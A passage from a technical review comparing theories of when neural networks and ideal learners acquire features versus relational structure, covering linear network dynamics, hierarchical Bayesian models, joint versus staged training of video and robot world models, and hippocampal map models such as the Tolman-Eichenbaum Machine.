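Whether broad distinctions come first depends on the data. Saxe and colleagues proved that they do when items inherit their properties through a family tree. In their model, each property starts with a random value at the root and has a small chance of flipping on every branch. Items with a recent common ancestor end up with similar properties, and broader splits have stronger modes. If every node has the same number of branches, learning time grows exponentially with depth in the tree.

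The order reverses in data where the groups at a middle level have opposite properties, not just different ones. The middle level then has the strongest modes, so the network learns it first. The same mathematics applies to structures other than trees. For items arranged in a ring, where neighbours share properties, the modes are waves, and the network learns the longest waves first. A grid should behave similarly. If nearby cells in the digit room shared properties, the network would tell the two halves of the room apart long before it could distinguish adjacent cells.

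Learning in sequence can also make the network temporarily worse at particular facts. In Saxe and colleagues' four-item example, only the canary can fly, so the correct answer is 1 for the canary and 0 for the salmon. The mode shared by all four items contributes 1/4 to the prediction that the salmon can fly, and the animal–plant mode contributes another 1/4. The bird–fish mode contributes −1/2, but the network learns it last. The prediction therefore climbs toward 0.5, then falls back to 0 as the network learns the bird–fish mode. This temporary error appears without any change in the data, and the total error over all facts never rises.

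For the question of features and structure, the biggest gap in this theory is that the input already identifies each item. The network never has to learn that two pictures show the same canary, so the theory predicts the order in which it learns distinctions among items, but not whether it learns to recognise items before it learns how they relate. Saxe and colleagues also note that a linear network can't bind items to roles in an event or infer causal structure.

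### When a feature becomes independent of its context

The inputs in Yang and colleagues' theory can be noisy vectors that mix shape and colour, not only ready-made labels. The question is when the network comes to represent shape the same way for red and blue objects.

The network's average activity for each kind of object is a sum of four parts: an overall average, a shape part *g*(S), a colour part *g*(C) and an interaction part *g*(SC). The shape part is added for squares and subtracted for circles, and the colour part works likewise for red and blue. The interaction part is added for red squares and blue circles and subtracted for the other two. Subtracting circles from squares then gives

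*u*(red) = 2[*g*(S) + *g*(SC)] and *u*(blue) = 2[*g*(S) − *g*(SC)].

If the two parts are perpendicular, the abstraction score, which is the cosine between these arrows, becomes

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν),

where ν is the squared length of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part. Yang and colleagues call shape the signal and the interaction the noise. With no interaction, α is 1. When the two parts are equally long, α is 0.

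Each part grows at its own speed. If λ is its squared length, Yang and colleagues find

dλ/d*t* = 2γ*p*λ/(1 + γλ)².

Here *p* is the part's strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the training targets. A large γ means that training puts only a light penalty on large output weights. While γλ is small, each part grows exponentially at a rate set by *p*, so even a modest advantage for shape soon becomes enormous. Once γλ is large, growth slows, and λ becomes proportional to √(*pt*). The ratio between the two parts then settles at a fixed value, and the final score is

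α(final) = (1 − √(ν*x*ν*y*)) / (1 + √(ν*x*ν*y*)),

where ν*x* and ν*y* are the interaction-to-shape ratios in the inputs and the targets. Suppose that the interaction is as strong as shape in the inputs (ν*x* = 1) and one-ninth as strong in the targets (ν*y* = 1/9). The square root is 1/3, so the final score is 0.5. If the targets are plain yes-or-no labels for shape and for colour, ν*y* is 0 and the score ends at 1 however messy the inputs are.

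The score can overshoot on the way to its final value. The next table shows this example, computed from Yang and colleagues' exact solution, starting with both parts at a size of one millionth.

| Time (arbitrary units) | Shape part, γλ | Interaction part, γλ | Abstraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.000006 | 1.00 |
| 86 | 10 | 0.014 | 1.00 |
| 257 | 20 | 3.6 | 0.70 |
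| 5,218 | 100 | 32 | 0.52 |

The score falls from 1.00 to 0.52 because the network is learning how shape and colour combine. It isn't forgetting shape, since the shape part grows throughout. If both parts start much larger, at 10 for example, the score climbs to about 0.5 and never gets much higher. As the starting values shrink, the time that the score stays near 1 grows without limit, so training could easily end before the fall begins.

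In this example, the network learns a single feature before it learns a combination of two features, which is a first step toward relational structure. This is again because the single feature is stronger in the inputs and targets taken together. If the combination were stronger, the network would learn it faster and the final score would be negative.

Adding layers moves the final score closer to the targets' score of 0.8. The final score is 0.5 with one hidden layer, 0.68 with three and 0.76 with nine. If the targets were less abstract than the inputs, adding layers would lower the score. Throughout training, the layers between the input and the last hidden layer have scores between those two. These layers all change at the same time, so the deeper ones are more abstract but don't learn later.

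Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small convolutional networks that had to judge the shape and colour of objects in images while other features, such as size and floor colour, varied at random. The results agreed qualitatively with the predictions. Larger initial weights lowered the highest score reached, and the final score was higher in deeper networks and rose from layer to layer. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the theory predicts that the final score depends more on the inputs and that clean targets no longer guarantee a score of 1.

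Yang and colleagues treat the output layer as always perfectly adjusted to the current hidden layer, as if it learned infinitely fast. They argue that the main behaviour persists when the output layer learns at an ordinary speed. Even so, because of this assumption, the theory can't be used to determine which of the two layers learns first.

### Learning the rule before the instances

Hierarchical Bayesian models describe what an ideal learner should believe after seeing a given amount of data. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) illustrates the approach with bags of black and white marbles. The lower level of knowledge is the mix of colours in each bag, and the upper level is a rule about bags in general, such as "each bag holds marbles of one colour". The paper calls such a rule an overhypothesis because it determines which hypotheses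 about a new bag are worth considering.

In their model, a number *k* describes how mixed the bags tend to be. When *k* is near 0, almost every bag has a single colour, and when *k* is large, every bag has about the same mix as the whole collection. If black and white are equally common overall, the chance that two marbles from one bag match is

(1 + *k*/2)/(1 + *k*).

The probability that two marbles from the same bag match is 95% for *k* = 0.1 and 75% for *k* = 1, so one matching pair favours the lower value by a factor of only about 1.3. But if a learner draws a pair from each of 32 bags and every pair matches, the factors multiply to more than 2,000. The learner is then confident that bags are uniform, though it has seen only two marbles from each.

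Kemp and colleagues kept the total at 64 marbles and varied the number of bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the model's estimates were confident for those bags but uncertain for bags in general. Its confidence in the general rule, that marbles in the same bag match, was highest with two marbles from each of 32 bags. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about this rule, because there was no second marble from any bag to compare.

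The model can even be more certain of the rule than of any of its instances. In another case, 22 of the 32 pairs were mixed, five were white and five were black. The model became fairly sure how mixed the bags tend to be, but remained uncertain about the make-up of any particular bag. The same learner can therefore acquire specific knowledge first, general knowledge first, or both at about the same speed, depending on the data.

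Once a model has learned a general rule, it can learn about new instances from little data. After 20 marbles from each of 10 all-white and 10 all-black bags, and then a single black marble from a new bag, the model predicted that 99% of the new bag was black. A version that could not learn the rule that each bag holds one color predicted 75%. Psychologists have reported that young children use general rules in a similar way when learning what new words refer to.

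Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, call this early arrival of general knowledge the "blessing of abstraction". Their ideal learner was given events from 50 small systems of four variables each. Its task was to infer which variables affected which in each system, along with the general laws of causation that held in all of them. Two of these laws were that an intervention, such as someone flipping a switch, has no cause inside the system, and that an intervention directly affects at most one variable.

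In most runs, the learner found the correct general theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the individual systems. By about 60 observations, it was as good at learning individual systems as a learner given the correct theory at the start. It found the theory early even though it considered more theories (691) than possible causal structures (543). This depended on seeing a variety of systems, and with only five it learned the theory very slowly, even when the total number of observations was the same.

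The learner acquired general knowledge before knowledge of the individual systems, but the general knowledge depended on having useful perceptual features from the start. The learner could observe a property that marked a variable as an intervention, comparable to a person's feeling of having caused something. Without any such cue, it learned the laws about interventions extremely slowly. Cues that marked only half of the interventions were enough to make learning fast.

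The blessing of abstraction isn't guaranteed either. Gershman points out that a general rule can draw on evidence from every instance, but is also further removed from the data because the instances vary randomly around it. If they vary widely, pooling them helps little and the rule is learned later. In an experiment, Gershman produced both fast and slow learning of abstract knowledge in the same task by changing how widely the instances varied.

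General knowledge is not necessarily relational, so these results do not support "structure first". "Bags are uniform" is a general rule about a feature, whereas the map of one particular room is specific and relational. The results do suggest how an agent could, by taking a short walk in each of many rooms, learn the layout they share before it knew any one room well.

Order is also measured differently in the two approaches. An ideal learner extracts everything from its data immediately, so its order is measured in observations, while a network can go through the same data thousands of times and learn something new on each pass, so its order is measured in training steps. Kemp and colleagues say explicitly that their model isn't meant to describe a psychological mechanism. In both approaches, knowledge supported by many examples tends to come early. This knowledge is a distinction shared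 by many items for the network and a rule shared by many bags for the ideal learner.

### A theory for relations

None of the theories above deals with chains of relations, such as knowing that one step right and one step down lead to the same cell as one diagonal step. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, gives every entity *a* a learned position *x*(*a*) and every relation a learned displacement *r*. To learn that a relation leads from *a* to *b*, the model reduces the error

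*x*(*a*) + *r* − *x*(*b*).

The diagonal rule then becomes *r*(diagonal) = *r*(right) + *r*(down). This equation isn't built into the model, so the model has to learn it from the facts.

Sometimes the training facts don't determine a rule. Suppose the model learns a step right from A to B, a step down from B to C, and a diagonal step from D to E in an unconnected part of the world. It can fit all three facts with any diagonal displacement by placing D and E to suit. If it also learns that a diagonal step leads from A to C, then a diagonal step must equal a step right plus a step down, because both routes start at A and end at C. Rydel gives a general test, in which a rule is determined only if it can be written as a weighted sum of the constraints that the training facts impose.

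When the facts do settle a rule, its error is a sum of parts that shrink exponentially:

error(*t*) = Σ *w*(*i*) exp(−λ(*i*)*t*/τ).

Each λ measures how strongly the facts constrain one combination of positions and displacements, and each *w* is that combination's share of the initial error. Rules that depend mostly on strongly constrained combinations emerge early.

Rydel trained models on 200 artificial worlds, each with 16 such rules, and recorded when each rule first worked reliably on facts left out of training. In the simplest model, the median time ranged from 4,000 passes through the data for the fastest rule to 21,438 for the slowest. The theory's predicted times had a median error of zero, to the nearest evaluation.

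This simplest model has only one matrix, yet it learns the rules at very different times. Saxe and colleagues' single-matrix network learned every mode at once, and the difference comes from the inputs. Theirs did not overlap, while Rydel's facts share entities and relations, so some combinations receive much more evidence than others. Depth also doesn't always spread learning out into stages. Adding matrices here made the rules emerge closer together: the slowest rule took 5.4 times as long as the fastest with one matrix, 2.0 times with two and 1.2 times with three.

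In another experiment, the models first learned two separate grids that used the same relations. They could correctly answer about one or fewer of 80 questions about how entities in one grid related to entities in the other. Rydel then added a single fact connecting the grids. After 30,000 more passes, the models averaged between 77.8 and 80 correct answers, while models that continued without the new fact answered fewer than one. The two-matrix model took a median of 3,771 passes to reach 72 correct answers. While the two grids moved into alignment, most of the models forgot at least one of the original facts, and all but one of those models later recovered.

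A flat curve for relational structure can therefore have two causes. The network may be learning slowly and need more training, or its data may not determine the structure, in which case more training on the same data won't help. In the digit room, a network might recognise the digits well but lack a complete map because the agent has never crossed the room. Features would then come first more because of the agent's route than because of how the network learns.

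Rydel's relations always combine by addition, which real ones often don't. Even the digit room breaks this rule at its edges, where a step right into a wall leaves the agent in place. The models are also linear, and they receive every entity and relation as a distinct label. Saxe and colleagues' animals, Kemp and colleagues' marbles and Rydel's entities are all given to the learner already identified. These theories therefore explain why some structure is learned before other structure, but not when a learner working from raw images would have symbols stable enough to learn its first relation.

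## Video and robot world models trained in one stage or several

The learners in these theories receive their items and places already labelled. Engineers who build world models for robots and cars start from camera images, so they must train an encoder as well as a predictor. Many train the encoder first and then freeze it, partly because the simplest way to train both together can produce a model that has learned nothing.

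### Why prediction error alone fails

Suppose that training reduces only the error in predicting the next internal representation. If *o* is the current observation, *a* the action and *o*′ the next observation, this error is

‖pred(enc(*o*), *a*) − enc(*o*′)‖².

The encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. If it gives every image the same code *c*, and the predictor always outputs *c*, the error is ‖*c* − *c*‖² = 0. This is the lowest possible error, but the codes can't be used to distinguish a 3 from a 7 in the digit room. Collapse can also be partial. If the encoder shrinks all its codes to a tenth of their size and the predictor shrinks its outputs to match, the error falls to a hundredth of what it was, although the predictions are no more accurate.

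An encoder trained together with the model that predicts its codes can make prediction trivial by giving every image the same code. Freezing the encoder prevents this because the targets no longer change. Reconstruction also prevents it, because a decoder can't rebuild each image from its code if all the codes are alike. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber first trained an autoencoder to compress single video frames, then a recurrent network to predict the compressed codes, and finally a small controller to choose actions. Dreamer, a later series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains its encoder and dynamics together and relies on pixel reconstruction.

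Reconstruction forces the codes to carry visual detail whether or not it matters. *Back to the Features* (Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving system that uses up capacity predicting how each leaf moves in the wind. Much recent work therefore predicts codes without rebuilding pixels, which brings back the problem of collapse.

### Predicting on top of a frozen encoder

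DINO-WM, a planning model by Zhou and colleagues, encodes images with DINOv2, which was trained without labels on more than 100 million images. DINOv2 stays frozen, and training adjusts only the predictor to reduce the squared error given above.

Baldassarre and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale in DINO-world. They trained a predictor with 1.1 billion parameters on about 66 million web videos, again with a frozen DINOv2 encoder. They froze the encoder because DINOv2 already captures a lot about objects and geometry, so the predictor doesn't have to start from nothing, and because joint training is technically difficult. They also argue that joint training works in narrow environments, but that in broad domains it is better to treat vision and dynamics as separate problems.

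Videos labelled with actions are scarce, so the learning of dynamics is also split into two stages. The predictor first learns from ordinary video how scenes change, then learns the effects of actions from a small set of labelled recordings. In Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the agent succeeded in 59.4% of attempts with a predictor pretrained on video and then fine-tuned, against 46.9% with one trained from scratch. When the pretrained predictor was frozen and only the new parts that handle actions were trained, the success rate was 49.4%.

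The choice of frozen encoder makes a large difference. In one test, the model forecasts which regions of a street scene will be road, car, pedestrian and so on half a second later. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, with 100 being perfect. The model scored 53.2 with DINOv2, 50.5 with an encoder trained to match images with text, and 13.0 with an encoder trained to compress images. Part of this gap probably has little to do with dynamics, because a linear classifier identifies the regions from the predicted features, and compression features may not suit it even when the prediction is right.

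Baldassarre and colleagues also compared DINO-world with V-JEPA, whose encoder and predictor train jointly. DINO-world scored 55.1 on the same forecast, and the better V-JEPA model scored 14.0. This is weak evidence against joint training because V-JEPA's predictor is meant to train the encoder by filling in hidden parts of a clip. Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor was not designed to forecast.

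V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, has a separate forecasting stage. According to *Latent-Foresight*, a new predictor learns to forecast from frozen encoder features. Those features come from an earlier stage of prediction on video, so they may already contain a good deal of information about how things move. Training the encoder first therefore doesn't guarantee that its features represent only what single frames look like. That assumption is safer for DINOv2, which learned from still images.

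Staged training is still common. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) trained the same predictor design on five frozen encoders, chosen to provide representations that might transfer between environments. They measured how far ahead a target could be before the model stopped reliably ranking an expert's actions above random ones. When the model predicted five steps ahead, this distance was between five and ten steps, depending on the encoder. A predictor 81 times larger made more accurate predictions but didn't extend the distance.

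### Training both parts without collapse

Some joint designs take their prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and block training corrections from passing through that copy. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, point out that researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why this works. Their own system has no such copy. It has about 15 million parameters, turns each frame into 192 numbers, and learns from pixels and actions by reducing

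prediction error + λ × SIGReg,

where λ is usually 0.1. SIGReg is a penalty for codes whose distribution differs from a standard multidimensional bell curve. To compute it, the training program projects a batch of codes onto 1,024 random directions and compares the spread along each one with an ordinary bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution that matches in every direction matches as a whole.

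The program compares the two distributions along one direction by averaging e^(i*th*) over the batch for several values of *t*, where *h* is the projected value. For a standard bell curve, this average is e^(−*t*²/2), which is about 0.14 at *t* = 2. If the encoder outputs zero for every image, the average is 1 at every *t*. That encoder therefore gets a large penalty despite its perfect prediction score.

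SIGReg alone would allow codes that spread images out according to accidental details. The prediction error discourages this because such details rarely help to predict the next frame. In the digit room, the exact strokes of the next digit are never predictable, but its class becomes more predictable as the model learns the map. Training would therefore increasingly favor keeping the class and discarding the strokes. If so, what the model has learned about structure would influence which features the encoder learns, as in the strong sense of learning together.

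Maes and colleagues found that the penalty's weight, λ, didn't need fine tuning. Success on Push-T stayed above 80% for values from 0.01 to 0.2 and dropped sharply at 0.5, where the penalty outweighed the prediction error. PLDM, an earlier jointly trained model, has a loss with seven terms and six weights to tune. Adding pixel reconstruction to LeWorldModel lowered its success from 96% to 86%, which is consistent with the criticism that reconstruction fills the codes with irrelevant detail.

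*Latent-Foresight* trains only part of its system jointly. A frozen DINOv2 backbone turns each frame into a grid with 3,072 numbers at every location. A small trainable encoder compresses these to 256, a decoder rebuilds the DINOv2 features from the compressed codes, and a predictor forecasts future codes. The compressor and predictor learn together, but DINOv2 had already learned the features that distinguish cars from roads. Any advantage over two-stage training therefore comes from learning the compression jointly with prediction, and provides little evidence about learning visual features and prediction together.

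The predictor learns by removing noise. It receives the codes of past frames and a noisy version of the next frame's code, and has to recover the clean one. Three safeguards work together:

- A normalisation step keeps each number in the code at zero mean and unit variance, so the encoder can't lower the error by shrinking everything.
- Stop-gradients treat the target code and its noisy version as fixed during each update. The prediction error can change the encoder only through the codes of past frames.
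- Two reconstruction terms require the decoder to rebuild the DINOv2 features, once from the encoder's own code and once from the predicted code.

The researchers removed these safeguards separately. Training collapsed without normalisation or without the stop-gradient on the target, even though the reconstruction terms were still there, so reconstruction is not always enough to prevent collapse. Without the stop-gradient on the noisy code, training remained stable but forecasts became worse. Removing the second reconstruction term did less harm.

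Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models*, ran into collapse in a different part of the system. They wanted to control a pretrained video generator, OpenSora, using videos with no record of the actions. Their action encoder takes two successive frames and outputs a code for what changed between them. The code consists of two symbols from a list of 32, which allows 1,024 different actions. The video generator then predicts the second frame from the first frame and this code. They train the predictor jointly with an action encoder rather than an image encoder.

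When the researchers trained a new action encoder together with the pretrained generator, the encoder soon gave nearly every change the same code. They suspect that the generator learned to ignore the codes, which were random at first, because it could already predict plausible video without them. The encoder therefore got no useful training signal. Starting with a well-trained action encoder didn't solve the problem, because its codes quickly deteriorated and recovered only slowly. When both parts started from random weights, the codes didn't collapse. This suggests that the collapse came more from a mismatch between the two parts than from the quality of the initial codes.

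Their solution was a warm-up of 8,000 steps, during which they froze the generator's pretrained weights and used its prediction error to train the action encoder and the new layers that feed the encoder's codes into the generator. They then trained everything together. Nikzad and colleagues also let one part of their map-learning model settle before the other could disturb it, but they started with the encoder. Here the generator had already learned how scenes change, and the action encoder was trained to fit it.

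### One stage against two

The best evidence on whether joint training works better comes from experiments that change the training schedule but keep the architecture the same. *Latent-Foresight* includes one such experiment. In the two-stage version, the compressor learns to reconstruct the DINOv2 features, then stays frozen while the predictor learns. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions for movable objects, such as cars and pedestrians, on a dataset of street scenes.

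| Forecast | Two stages | One stage |
|---|---|---|
| Low resolution, short-term | 62.6 | 64.1 |
| Low resolution, mid-term | 53.0 | 53.9 |
| High resolution, short-term | 70.4 | 72.6 |
| High resolution, mid-term | 58.1 | 59.9 |

The gains are small but consistent, and reconstruction was equally accurate in both versions. The difference was larger on a second driving dataset, where the share of pixels with roughly correct depth in predictions 0.75 seconds ahead rose from 75.9% to 80.8%.

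Another result helps explain the advantage. Enlarging the code from 256 numbers per location to 1,152 preserved the DINOv2 features slightly better but lowered the mid-term score from 53.4 to 52.0. The code that best preserves the current frame isn't necessarily the one that makes the next frame easiest to predict, and a compressor trained only on reconstruction can't take into account how predictable the next frame will be.

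Wang and colleagues compared one joint schedule with several two-stage ones. The table gives the Fréchet video distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated videos differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. "8 + 52" means the action encoder was trained for 8,000 steps, then the video generator for 52,000. In the joint version, the first 8,000 training steps are the warm-up.

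| Test videos | Two stages, 8 + 52 | Two stages, 30 + 30 | Two stages, 30 + 52 | Joint, 8 + 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms (Open X-Embodiment) | 296.6 | 291.3 | 281.1 | 278.9 |
| People, filmed from their own viewpoint | 267.9 | 260.1 | 259.3 | 252.5 |
| Robots (AgiBot) | 196.2 | 185.6 | 180.5 | 174.9 |
| Robot tasks absent from training (LIBERO) | 190.1 | 167.8 | 167.1 | 158.4 |

Joint training gives the lowest distance in every row. It also takes more computation for the same number of steps, because each joint step runs through the large video generator, while the first stage of two-stage training uses much smaller networks. The 30 + 52 column mostly controls for this difference, since its generator gets as many updates as in the joint version and its action encoder is also trained separately for a long time.

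The same column also shows that much of the harm from two-stage training came from freezing the action encoder too early. Training the encoder for 30,000 steps instead of 8,000 closed between 56% and 88% of the gap between the first and last columns. Joint training still beat this longer schedule, but by only about 1% to 5%. Saxe and colleagues' equations also predict harm from freezing too early.

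The differences were much larger when Wang and colleagues used the models to control a simulated robot. They compared less fully trained versions, with 38,000 steps for the joint model and 60,000 for the two-stage one. Over five tasks, planning succeeded in 21.2% of attempts with the joint model and 7.7% with the two-stage model. Real robot actions had to be translated into each model's learned codes, and the translation was imperfect. On LIBERO, the two models generated about equally good video from codes taken directly from the recordings, with distances of 74.7 for the joint model and 73.5 for the two-stage model (lower is better). With translated codes, the distances were 93.7 and 115.5. The joint model therefore did better in this test because it tolerated slightly wrong codes, possibly because it had trained on codes that kept changing.

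Comparisons between LeWorldModel and DINO-WM are harder to interpret because the two differ in much more than their training schedule. DINO-WM uses an encoder pretrained on a huge, varied collection of images and represents each frame with about 200 times as many vectors, while LeWorldModel learns only from recordings of the task. An overlapping team tested both again, along with PLDM, in *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). On Push-T, planning succeeded in 94% of attempts with LeWorldModel, 92% with DINO-WM and 78% with PLDM. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, it succeeded in 86% of attempts with DINO-WM, 72% with LeWorldModel and 62% with PLDM. DINO-WM, with its frozen encoder, thus did better in the more visually complex environment, as one would expect from Baldassarre and colleagues' argument.

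DINO-WM's frozen encoder may also depend less on the colours in the task recordings. Maes and colleagues changed the agent's colour in a harder version of Push-T, where success was lower even before the change. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 50.8% to 12%, while DINO-WM's fell from 20% to 18%. This is only a hint, because DINO-WM started with a much lower success rate and had less room to fall.

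Planning success is also an imperfect measure of how well a model has learned dynamics. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, and planned five steps ahead. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty. The planner chose the actions that brought the scene closest to the target within five steps, but the actions needed to reach a more distant target don't always do that. The original LeWorldModel tests largely avoid this problem because each plan covers 25 environment steps and the goal comes from 25 steps later in a recording.

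### What probes find in LeWorldModel

Maes and colleagues trained probes to estimate physical quantities from the finished models' codes. The table gives the correlation between the linear probe's estimates and the true values, where 1 is perfect.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: block position | 0.986 | 0.938 | 0.997 |
| Push-T: block angle | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.979 |
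| Cube task: cube position | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| Cube task: rotation of the arm's tip | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.828 |
| Cube task: speed of the arm's joints | 0.095 | 0.115 | 0.763 |

LeWorldModel's codes contain precise information about where things are, though nothing in its training specified that positions matter. They contain much less about rotation in the three-dimensional task. Nonlinear probes raised the correlation for the arm's tip only to 0.213, so the information wasn't just hard for a linear probe to read. A single still image doesn't show speed directly, so the 0.763 for DINO-WM presumably reflects regularities in the recordings, where the arm tends to move in similar ways from similar positions.

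All of these are properties of the current scene, and most are input features. A model can represent them well and still represent the dynamics poorly. Two-Room, in which a dot has to pass through a door to reach a target, may be such a case. A linear probe read the dot's position equally well from LeWorldModel and PLDM (0.996 for both), yet LeWorldModel planned worse there than PLDM or DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues conclude that the dynamics or the planning procedure is at fault, rather than missing information about position. They also suggest that a world with one moving dot is too simple to fill a 192-dimensional bell curve, which may leave the codes less well organised.

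A more direct test of the dynamics measured the distance between the model's prediction and the encoding of the next frame. When an object jumped to a random place, this distance rose significantly in all three environments. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not significant. The result is consistent with the model having learned something about how objects move, but a model that always predicted no movement would also make a large error when an object jumped. The weak response to colour could mean that the encoder hardly represents colour.

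### What the researchers measured during training

Better performance from joint training implies that the prediction error improved the encoder or that the changing encoder improved the predictor. It doesn't show whether the network learned features or relational structure first. In the digit room, a jointly trained network might learn all four digits early and the map much later, using the map's error only to correct a few ambiguous digits near the end. It would beat a two-stage version even though it learned the features first. Another network could reach the same score while learning the digits and the map together. The success of frozen encoders also leaves the order open, because it shows only that features learned beforehand can be good enough to support a predictor.

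None of these papers tracked features and dynamics with separate probes on successive snapshots. Maes and colleagues did find that, as LeWorldModel learned Push-T, the SIGReg penalty dropped sharply at the start and then levelled off, but the prediction error continued to fall. The early drop means only that the codes had spread out into roughly the distribution the penalty favours. What the encoder represented could still have changed a great deal afterwards, so these measurements don't show that the features settled before the dynamics.

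They also trained a decoder to turn codes into pictures, purely for inspection. Early in training, the pictures showed mainly slow features, which are the parts of a scene that change little from frame to frame. More of the scene appeared later. Slow features are the easiest to predict because copying their current values is nearly enough, so one would expect this order if prediction error influences which features the model learns first. The pictures show the order in which features appeared, but not when the model learned what actions do.

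The third measurement was the straightness of the codes' path through a clip. If *z*, *z*′ and *z*″ are the codes of three successive frames, straightness is the cosine of the angle between *z*′ − *z* and *z*″ − *z*′, averaged over many clips. The paths became straighter throughout training, although no term in the loss rewarded this. A straight path is easier to extrapolate, so the encoder was probably still adapting to prediction after the codes had spread out. This is evidence against a simple sequence in which the encoder finishes learning first and the predictor learns afterwards.

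The falling prediction error doesn't show when the model learned dynamics either. In joint training the targets change along with the encoder, so an error of 0.1 at one snapshot and 0.05 at another are measured in different spaces. A fairer measure would be to freeze the encoder at each snapshot, train a new predictor on it for a fixed time, and test that predictor on a fixed quantity such as the block's future position. Comparing the new predictor with the original would help to separate what the encoder had made learnable from what the system had already learned.

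Wang and colleagues came closest to testing whether two parts help each other learn. In one experiment, they froze the video generator after the warm-up and continued training only the action side. A probe's error in reading real robot actions from the learned codes kept falling, but it fell much faster when the generator was learning too. In the other experiment, they froze the action encoder after the warm-up. Video quality improved for a while, then levelled off well below that of the joint version. Each part learned better when the other could change. Freezing one part at a time is the kind of intervention needed to support the strong sense of learning together.

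The second experiment has the same weakness as the 8 + 52 schedule, because it froze the action encoder after only 8,000 steps, when it still had much to learn. The pairing also differs from features and relational structure, since an action code summarises the change between two frames and so belongs at least partly to the dynamics. The generator had also learned how scenes look and move during pretraining, long before the first measurement.

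## Models of the hippocampus that learn maps

Video and robot models store what they learn about how the world changes in the predictor's weights, and researchers have to infer it from the models' forecasts and plans. Several models of the hippocampus contain a more explicit map, such as a table of transitions or a code for position, which researchers can compare with the true layout. The two best-known of these models receive symbols instead of images. More recent ones add perception, which creates the same circular problem as in the digit room, because the map needs stable symbols but could also help to produce them.

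### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

At each step, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine receives the identity of one of 45 objects and the move that led to it, and must predict the next object. Each object is encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1, so every pair of objects is equally different and the model never has to recognise anything. The objects are placed at random, so the model can infer the layout only from the moves and from when objects reappear.

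The structural code, *g*, represents the current position. Each kind of move *a* has its own matrix of learned weights, *W*(*a*), which turns the current code into the next one:

*g*′ = *f*(*g* + *W*(*a*)*g*),

where *f* keeps every value between −1 and 1. Neuroscientists call this path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. A good code differs from place to place, so that memories of different places don't mix. It must also be the same whenever the agent returns to a place, whatever route it took. An untrained model doesn't know even that a step right and a step left cancel out.

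The sensory code, *x*, represents the object. The program converts each object into a pair of active units out of ten, which allows exactly 45 combinations, and smooths them over recent steps. The binding code, *p*, combines the other two. Each of its units is active only when a particular structural unit and a particular sensory unit are both active, so it records what was where. The model stores these records in a matrix of connections, *M*:

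*M*′ = λ*M* + η(*p* − *p̂*)(*p* + *p̂*)ᵀ.

Here *p̂* is the record that the structural code predicted, λ sets how slowly old memories fade, and η sets how strongly the model stores new ones. If the prediction was right, *p* − *p̂* is zero and the model adds nothing to *M*. To predict the next object, the model updates *g*, uses *g* to retrieve a record from *M*, and reads the object off that record.

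Training adjusts the weights *W* slowly, once every 25 steps, and keeps them from one environment to the next. The connections *M* change quickly, at every step, and the program erases them whenever the agent enters a new environment. On grids of about 60 to 130 places, the agent spent roughly 2,000 to 5,000 steps in each environment. The model typically needed 200 to 300 environments, or about 50,000 updates of *W*, to learn the structure and how to use its memory.

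After that, it needs little experience of a new room. It can predict an object the second time it visits the object's location, even if it arrives from a new direction. For example, a walk of 15 moves can visit every cell in a 4 by 4 room. A learner that knows how grids work can then predict what lies across all 24 borders between cells, although it has crossed only 15 of them.

The order of learning therefore depends on the period considered. The model learns structure slowly over the whole of training, but in each later room it already has the structure before it encounters any of the objects. The model's designers built in this order by keeping one set of weights and erasing the other.

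During training, the structural code and the memory depend on each other. The model can retrieve its memory of a place only if *g* returns to the same value there, and it can improve *g* only by checking whether the retrieved memory was right. Training therefore has to pass errors back through the memory. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* describes several aids for this. Early in training, for example, the program gives less weight to every loss term except the error in predicting objects, and it keeps λ and η low. Even so, the model at this stage needs many visits to a place to remember what is there, because it has not yet learned the layout rules or how to use its memory. This mutual dependence is between a map and a memory, not between a map and sensory features.

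The trained structural units resemble grid cells, which are neurons next to the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced locations. The binding units resemble hippocampal place cells, which fire in particular places. When an animal changes rooms, these places seem to change at random, but the model predicts that a place cell tends to start firing at a spot where the same grid cells fire. In recordings, a grid cell's activity at a place cell's preferred spot in one environment correlated with its activity at the same place cell's preferred spot in another. The correlation was 0.32 in rats, 0.27 in mice and 0.31 in the model's units. This is decent evidence that animals carry a structural code into new rooms, but these animals already had grid cells, so the recordings don't show how the code developed.

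### Several copies of one symbol

George and colleagues call their model a clone-structured cognitive graph, though later papers often write "causal" instead of "cognitive". It resolves aliasing by giving each symbol several hidden states, or clones. Suppose a model is trained on the sequences A–C–E and B–C–D. With only one state for C, it can't use what came before C, so it predicts D and E with equal probability. A second clone of C solves this, because one clone can link A to E and the other can link B to D. In the digit room, the model needs at least four clones of the 3, one for each cell that shows it.

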